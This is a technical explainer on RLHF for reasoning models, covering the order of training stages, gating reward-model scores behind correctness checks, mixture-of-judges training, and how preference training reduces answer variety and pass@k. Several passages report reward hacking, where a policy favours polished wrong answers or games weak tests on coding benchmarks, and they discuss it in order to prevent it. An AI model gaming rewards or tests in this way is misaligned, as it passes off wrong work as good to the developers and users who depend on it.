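How long a language model can safely be trained with a chat reward model depends on the reward model and the training method. When NVIDIA ran RLHF on a 7B reasoning model with a 7B reward model, training eventually collapsed. To delay the collapse, a second run averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so that long answers no longer counted for more. A third run also standardized the rewards in each group and applied the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. All three runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001.

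| Method | Best checkpoint before collapse | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | Step 350 | 46.6 | 52.6% | 47.5% |
| With loss averaged per answer | Step 550 | 48.7 | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| With bounded rewards as well | Step 950 | 50.8 | 51.2% | 48.0% |

An extra 600 steps raised the chat score by about 4 points and changed math and coding accuracy by less than 2 points. With a 72B reward model, training was stable without any of these measures. A 400-step limit would therefore have stopped the least stable of these runs too late and the run with the 72B reward model earlier than necessary.

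Step counts also leave out large differences in batch size. NVIDIA's 800 steps of RLHF each used 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt, or about 820,000 answers in all. If DeepSeek kept the batch size from its first stage, its 400 steps used about 205,000 answers, some of them to reasoning problems.

### RLHF before math and code

NVIDIA initially trained on math and code before running RLHF. It later reversed the order because RLHF gave the math stage a better starting point. After RLHF, the policy was more accurate than the SFT checkpoint, repeated itself less and needed fewer steps of math training. Doing the general training first also reduces the risk that chat training will overwrite specialized skills.

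Here are the scores of the 8B thinking model after each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.6% | 56.7% | 71.7 | 66.3% |
| RLHF | 75.1% | 67.3% | 89.9 | 45.5% |
| Instruction following | 72.3% | 65.9% | 86.3 | 83.3% |
| Math | 80.2% | 68.1% | 84.0 | 84.7% |
| Code | 81.8% | 71.0% | 85.4 | 83.1% |
| Software engineering | 81.4% | 71.4% | 85.8 | 83.7% |

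Instruction-following training lowered both math and coding accuracy, but the later stages more than made up for the loss. They would also have made up for a small loss during RLHF. The final Arena-Hard score, however, was 4 points lower than the score right after RLHF. Most of that drop came during instruction-following training, even though that stage's reward included the chat reward model's score.

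The table has no results for the reverse order, and NVIDIA publishes no scores from its early attempt, so the size of the advantage is unknown. NVIDIA's main reason for running RLHF first applies best to a policy whose responses are too long.

### Changes of order in 2026

NVIDIA changed the order of training stages again in its next model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best order depends on the model's behavior, and that better SFT data and harder training tasks had changed that behavior. The new order is instruction following, a mixture of science questions and tool use, distillation, RLHF, long documents, code, and then software engineering.

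Instruction-following training was moved before RLHF because it can lower chat quality, which RLHF then restores. RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores with the new reward model, a 235-billion-parameter language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. It compares every pair among 16 answers to a prompt, 120 comparisons in all.

NVIDIA also shortened RLHF from about 800 steps to about 30 and added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03 to protect other skills. Yang and colleagues report that this stage did not degrade performance in other domains, but they give no math or coding scores from just before and after RLHF.

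The distillation stage offers another way to keep a chat reward model away from math. The researchers trained a separate copy of the SFT checkpoint with RLHF and used it as a teacher for chat prompts only. For math prompts, the teacher was the SFT checkpoint itself, which no reward model had touched. The policy writes its own answer, and each token receives the advantage

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

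where $y_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt with the answer so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the policy gives it 30%, the advantage is +0.69, so the update makes that token more likely.

In a test on math prompts alone, distillation raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO with a correctness reward reached 91.0% after 25 steps. Yang and colleagues describe 92.0% as a return to the teacher's level, so the policy had apparently lost about 2 points since SFT. If so, a chat reward model didn't cause the loss, because the stages before distillation didn't use one.

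Distillation also worked quickly for chat. The score on difficult prompts in Arena-Hard v2 rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, compared with 80.7 after 160 steps of RLHF from the same checkpoint. This comparison doesn't count the training of the chat teacher, which itself needed RLHF.

Other recipes from 2026 put preference training at different points. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), also from NVIDIA, describes RLHF as the last reinforcement learning stage, meant to improve instruction following, robustness and overall interaction quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) puts RLHF before training on tool use and software tasks. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages with mostly right-or-wrong rewards. Only the final stage, which trains general behavior, uses a reward model's score.

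| Recipe | What comes before preference training | What comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | SFT | Instruction following, math, code, software engineering |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction following, science and tools, distillation | Long documents, code, software engineering |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | SFT | Tool use and software tasks |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 (DPO) | SFT | Verifiable rewards |
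| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning | Nothing |
| Rufus-Air | Reasoning, code, instruction following, tools | Nothing |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiable rewards, software engineering | No further training of the main model |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* | Verifiable rewards | Nothing |

If preference training comes last, no later stage can recover the accuracy it loses. Yet the recipes that end this way don't show large losses. DeepSeek-R1's math and coding scores rose over its mixed stage, Rufus-Air finished with nearly the same AIME scores it had after reasoning training, and Qwen3-32B lost 2 to 3 points in thinking mode over its last two stages. Ending with preference training therefore seems workable if that stage is short or includes math and code with reliable rewards. Developers who care most about accuracy are safer training on math and code last.

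### Using both rewards on one prompt

Some prompts have a checkable part and a part that only a reader can judge. The simplest way to combine the rewards for the two parts is to add them. *TÜLU 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) found that using verifiable rewards alone worked better than adding the reward model's scores, which seemed to introduce noise. After DPO, the released recipe uses a scoring function instead of a reward model, and the team's announcement, *Tülu 3*, reports that this stage raised average performance across benchmarks.

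Adding the reward model's score to a correctness reward makes the result depend on the reward model's scale. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the reward model's scores differ by 3 points, a polished wrong answer can get a higher total than a correct one. If every answer is wrong, the reward model's scores alone determine which of them becomes more likely.

A gate avoids both problems. For its thinking models, NVIDIA used one to train instruction following, where a program can check a word limit but not whether a summary is any good. Rewarding only the word limit had lowered chat quality in early experiments. The gated reward for answer $i$ is

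$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z_i) & \text{if the answer passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the reward model's score, standardized within the group of answers to the same prompt. Since $\sigma(z_i)$ lies between 0 and 1, every answer that passes earns more than every answer that fails.

The same formula would work for math. Take the four answers from the earlier example, in which a reward model's preference for polish lowered accuracy from 75% to 67%:

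| Answer | Result | Reward model's score | Advantage from the score alone | Gated reward | Advantage from the gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct | 1.0 | −1.2 | 1.24 | +0.2 |
| Plain | Correct | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.31 | +0.4 |
| Polished | Wrong | 2.0 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Polished | Correct | 2.2 | +1.2 | 1.76 | +1.0 |

With the gate, the same size of update raises accuracy on this problem to 90%, and the polished correct answer still gains the most. If all the answers fail the check, they all get zero reward and none becomes more likely. If they all pass, only the reward model's scores determine which become more likely, which is harmless only if the check is thorough. With a check as weak as the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment, many wrong programs would pass the gate.

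### The mixture of judges

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the gate to several checks at once. Developers who train on many tasks usually combine reward models using weights they choose by intuition. The paper's method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), instead gives each task its own set of judges. A judge can be a program that compares a math answer with a reference or runs unit tests, or a language model that checks for problems such as false claims. The policy learns to raise the reward model's score while satisfying the judges.

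An answer has to satisfy all the judges for its task. *Mixture of judges* (gaetanlop, 2024), a code contribution that implements this part of the method, marks an answer as a violation if it fails any one of them. This makes bad answers less likely to pass, but mistaken rejections add up. If each of five judges wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 23% of good answers. Each extra judge therefore needs a low rate of mistaken rejections.

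The experiments used Llama 3.0 70B and covered general conversation, instruction following, math and coding, engagement, and safety. *Scaling Multi-Objective Optimization* (He, 2024), which summarizes the results, reports that CGPO consistently outperformed PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues report that ordinary PPO was prone to severe reward hacking on popular coding benchmarks and that CGPO prevented it. This supports using unit tests alongside a reward model. However, CGPO also changes the optimizer and trains each task with its own settings, so the comparison with PPO doesn't show how much the judges contributed on their own.

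### Sorting a mixed set of prompts

A developer with a mixed set of prompts can decide how to score each one by asking these questions in order:

1. **Can a program check everything that matters?** Use the check alone. Math problems with stored answers and programming tasks with thorough tests belong here.
2. **Can a program check an important part?** Use the check as a gate, and let the reward model rank the answers that pass.
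3. **Does the answer depend on technical correctness that no program can check?** Leave the prompt out of RLHF. Examples are a proof without a reference solution and a review of a program's design. Answers that an expert has approved can go into supervised fine-tuning instead.
4. **Does the prompt resemble the reward model's training data?** If so, use the reward model. If not, collect preferences for that kind of prompt first, or leave it out.

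The request "explain and fix this function" falls under the second question. The tests should include inputs that the original function fails on, to check the repair, and inputs that it handles correctly, to catch new bugs. An answer that fails any test scores zero. If the code passes, the reward model scores the whole answer, so that a clear explanation gets a higher score than a confusing one.

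The explanation can still be wrong when the code is right. A policy might fix an error at the end of a list but attribute it to a variable name, and a chat reward model could easily miss the mistake. The developer can check part of the explanation by also asking for an input on which the old function fails. A program then runs both functions on that input, and the answer passes only if the old function fails and the new one works.

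Sorting prompts by topic alone will miss some that require correct arithmetic. "Plan a dinner for 12 people on $300" looks like everyday chat, but the total has to stay within the budget. A program can check the total if the prompt asks for it in a fixed format. Otherwise, the reward model may score a cheerful menu that costs $340 above a plainer one that costs less than $300. Reading a few hundred of the prompts assigned to the reward model shows how common such cases are.

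If the developer also plans to train with verifiable math and coding rewards, RLHF can go before that stage, and the developer should check chat quality again at the end. If RLHF has to come last, a short run with frequent checkpoints is safer, because the developer can stop when accuracy on held-out problems falls by more than an acceptable amount. If accuracy falls that far before chat quality is good enough, the developer can finish RLHF on a separate copy of the model and then distill, using that copy as the teacher for chat prompts and the checkpoint from before RLHF as the teacher for math and code.

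## Loss of variety and its cost when many answers are sampled

Most accuracy figures so far are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. This is the right measure for a chat assistant that gives each user a single answer. A system that samples many programs and keeps one that passes its tests depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. RLHF can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

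### How pass@1 and pass@k come apart

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per sample, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Suppose a model solves every problem with probability 0.3 before training. After training, it solves 40% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Samples per problem | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
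|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

A developer who measures only pass@1 sees a gain of 6 points. But with two samples per problem, the model already scores lower than it did before training, and its score can't exceed 40% however many samples are drawn.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

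$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Each set is equivalent to $k$ fresh attempts, so the estimate is right on average. For example, if 3 of 10 samples are correct, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 91.7%.

Substituting the observed rate of 0.3 directly into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives only 83.2%. This estimate is too low on average because underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

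*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k depends only on each problem's $p$, so it does not measure variety itself. A model that always writes the same correct proof gets the same score as one that varies among five correct proofs. Lost variety lowers pass@k only if it makes correct answers rarer on problems that the model used to solve occasionally.

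### Why RLHF narrows a model's answers

Part of the loss of variety comes from the objective. When the KL penalty is weak, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and a chat reward model rarely gives two correct solutions the same score. If the reference model generates two correct solutions equally often and one scores 0.2 higher, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ generates that one about 55 times as often as the other. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists low entropy (little randomness in the output) as a characteristic of RLHF models.

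Annotators' tastes can add to the effect. Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term *typicality bias* for people's tendency to prefer familiar text. A reward model that learns this tendency would give higher scores to answers that the reference model already finds likely. If its score includes a term $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r'(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

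where $r'$ is the rest of the score. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent on the reference probability is 5.

Suppose a model tries one of three approaches to a problem, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $r'$ is the same for all three. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them gives 92%, 7% and 1%. The effect on accuracy depends on which approach is correct:

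| Correct approach | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common one | 50% → 92% | 99.9% → 100% |
| The least common one | 20% → 0.9% | 89% → 9% |
| Average, if both kinds of problem are equally frequent | 35% → 46% | 95% → 55% |

In this example, the reward model has no information about correctness, but pass@1 still rises by 11 points because the most common approach is often right. Sampling at a low temperature similarly favors likely answers, but a user can raise the temperature again.

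### Early evidence from summaries

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that RLHF makes a model's output less varied. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), the experiment used SFT and PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to write summaries. PPO made the summaries less varied, both in their wording and by a neural measure of similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the loss appeared both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

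A summary has many acceptable versions and no answer key, so this experiment is evidence of lost variety but not of lower pass@k.

### Base and instruct models on code

The clearest comparison on code is in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), which compares many programs sampled from the base and instruct versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models did worse with one sample, but with enough samples all three matched or overtook their instruct versions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, only the DeepSeek base model did so.

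They also tested a simple filter that discards any program failing the few public tests supplied with a problem. With this filter, the base models almost always exceeded the pass@1 of their instruct versions. Many of the base models' failures were therefore easy to detect, and their better programs were good enough to compete with those of the instruct versions.

These comparisons don't isolate RLHF, because they cover all of the instruct models' training after pretraining, including SFT. The repeated-sampling experiments used a temperature of 0.9 for nearly every model. An instruct model might need a higher temperature than its base version to produce equally varied programs, so part of the reversal could come from the sampling settings.

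### What happens at the preference stage

Few papers report pass@k just before and after a preference stage. Tülu 3 does so for HumanEval, allowing ten attempts per problem. DPO lowered the score by 0.5 points for the larger model and by 2.3 points, or about four problems, for the smaller one. Without single-attempt scores for the same checkpoints, it is unclear whether the models lost variety or became a little worse at coding.

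Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| 7B model line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
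| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both model lines that used SFT and DPO, SFT removed more variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT narrowed the Think models' output so much because the training data came from only two teacher models, and that this left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct models learned from more sources and lost more variety at the DPO stage than the Think models did. Some of the preference pairs used at that stage came from a GPT judge. On GSM8K, however, DPO slightly increased the Instruct model's variety.

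Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. On math, the fall among correct answers was 57% to 64% as large as the fall among all answers. It was 38% as large on MBPP and less than 10% as large on HumanEval. A developer who measures only overall variety would therefore greatly overestimate the loss of variety among correct programs.

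### More distinct programs, more duplicates

Shypula and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion for code. They wrote 108 open-ended prompts that specify a function's input but let the model decide what the function does, and sampled 32 programs for each prompt. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and counted two valid programs as different if their outputs differed on any input.

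Shypula and colleagues found more variety in preference-trained models than in SFT models when they took validity into account, but among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models generally produced more duplicates. For example, suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid and all 12 are different, while a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs out of 32, of which 16 are different. Distinct valid programs rise from 38% to 50% of all samples, but 12 of the preference-trained model's 28 valid programs are repeats.

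The result is weaker evidence about chat preferences than it appears. The increase from SFT to DPO was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The increase from SFT to reinforcement learning was large (p = 0.004). But the researchers avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's preference-trained models, so this second comparison seems to rest on Tülu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards.

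The validity check also doesn't test correctness. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and the open-ended prompts have no right answer. The experiment is useful to someone who wants many different working programs, for example as synthetic training data, but it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' results on pass@k.

### The separate dispute over verifiable rewards

Most recent work on pass@k concerns models trained with verifiable rewards. According to Rath and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute over these models by reporting that, across six reinforcement learning algorithms, trained models beat their base models at small k but fell behind once k reached the tens to hundreds. Raising the trained models' temperature narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) reports a similar reversal for GRPO, with the base model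 overtaking the trained one by k = 16.

Other results depend on the starting model. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), GRPO on math raised a Llama model's average accuracy by 0.93 points but lowered its pass@k by 3.26. A stronger Qwen model gained substantially on both measures, though its pass@k fell on AIME. Researchers also disagree about whether GRPO makes a model's output more or less random.

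None of this is evidence about chat reward models. When every sample for a problem fails, a verifiable reward has no effect on the policy, but a chat reward model can lead the policy to repeat one mistake in most samples and make rare correct answers even rarer. If the training prompts contain no math or code, however, pass@k on those subjects might hardly change.

### When many samples matter

Pass@k matters most when a program can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for code, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of sampling disappeared without the tests.

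Majority voting takes the most common final answer, so it needs no tests. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the accuracy of Olmo 3's base model by 24 points and that of the finished Think model by 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the Think model's nearly identical answers, but that model already scored 93%, so it could have gained at most 7 points. They also compared two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra problems, neither of which was near that limit. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

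Developers also sample many answers and fine-tune models on the correct ones. With ten samples per problem, the model in the opening example would produce at least one correct solution for 97% of the problems before RLHF and 40% after.

Later reinforcement learning suffers in the same way. Under GRPO, a problem contributes to learning from a verifiable reward only if its group contains both right and wrong answers. With eight samples per group, the chance of this is

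$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

In the opening example, the average chance that eight sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones falls from 94% before training to 23% after. The trained model never solves some problems, and on those it solves 90% of the time, all eight answers are often correct. A developer who plans to run RLHF before training on verifiable rewards should therefore check pass@8 as well as pass@1. The risk doesn't rule out this order, since NVIDIA ran RLHF first and math training later, and it worked well.

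### Measuring pass@k fairly

The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The best temperature can also differ between checkpoints. If RLHF has made a model less random, comparing the checkpoints from before and after RLHF at 0.6 may give the earlier one a more useful spread of answers.

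In a fair test, the evaluator samples from each checkpoint at several temperatures, such as 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, picks the best one for each value of k on half the problems, and reports the score on the other half. If the RLHF model catches up at a higher temperature, changing the temperature is enough. If it stays behind at every temperature, the correct answers have probably become too rare for random sampling to recover.

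A test with few samples can miss problems that a model solves only rarely. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 samples contain no correct answer. Estimating pass@100 therefore requires at least 100 samples per problem, and preferably more.

In mathematics, a very large k also makes it more likely that a model gets a correct answer by luck. For example, 1,000 uniform random guesses among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the right one 63% of the time. Reading some of the rare correct solutions shows whether their reasoning leads to the answer. In code, thorough tests make lucky successes less likely.

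Every comparison of training methods should include the starting checkpoint. Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math with either GRPO or fine-tuning on its own shortest correct answers. On hard MATH problems, GRPO did better than fine-tuning at pass@1 and pass@2. But the starting checkpoint had higher average scores than both at every k up to 16, so GRPO had only lost less accuracy than fine-tuning, and even its difference from the starting checkpoint was within the noise.

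### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature is the cheapest remedy to try, but it often changes only small details of a program. Wang and colleagues' method, PlanSearch, varies the idea behind the program instead:

1. The model writes several observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. It derives further observations from each small combination of the first ones.
3. It turns each resulting combination into a plan, then writes another plan on the assumption that the first was wrong.
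4. It translates each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini supports the emphasis on ideas. The researchers sampled 25 programs from each of 375 plans, which covered 75 problems that the model solved only some of the time. Most plans led to a correct program either almost always or almost never, so sampling more programs from a bad plan rarely helps.

The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by models from 2024.

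| Model | One sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 PlanSearch samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The gains ranged from 11.6 to 21.4 points for the first four models but were negligible for o1-mini, a reasoning model that already solved over 90% of problems with ordinary sampling. PlanSearch often lowered pass@1 because it deliberately generates many unusual plans. It also used about 1,428 tokens per program, compared with 244 for ordinary sampling. When both methods used the same number of tokens, PlanSearch was better only with at least 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for about seven PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary ones. Filtering programs by public tests made the method more practical, because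 Wang and colleagues then reached 77.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 20 submissions instead of 200.

When Karouzos and colleagues had the Think models skip their reasoning, variety did not recover, and accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. They recommend using more teacher models for SFT data. Olmo 3's developers started the Instruct model from the Think SFT checkpoint and fine-tuned it on data from more sources. This step restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, though some of that recovery may come from the extra training itself.

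Changes to reinforcement learning can help too, but the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* reports that a KL penalty helped prevent the loss of variety, and that training directly for pass@k improved pass@256 with little change in pass@1. *The Choice of Divergence* replaced the usual KL penalty with one based on a different measure of distance from the starting model, which raised both average accuracy and pass@k. But when Rath and colleagues added a penalty to their fine-tuning on correct answers, pass@k barely changed.

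Developers using a chat reward model would have to test these changes themselves, along with blends of the SFT and RLHF weights. Meanwhile, they can use the RLHF model to answer users and, if the SFT checkpoint has a higher pass@k, use that checkpoint to collect training data or search for programs.
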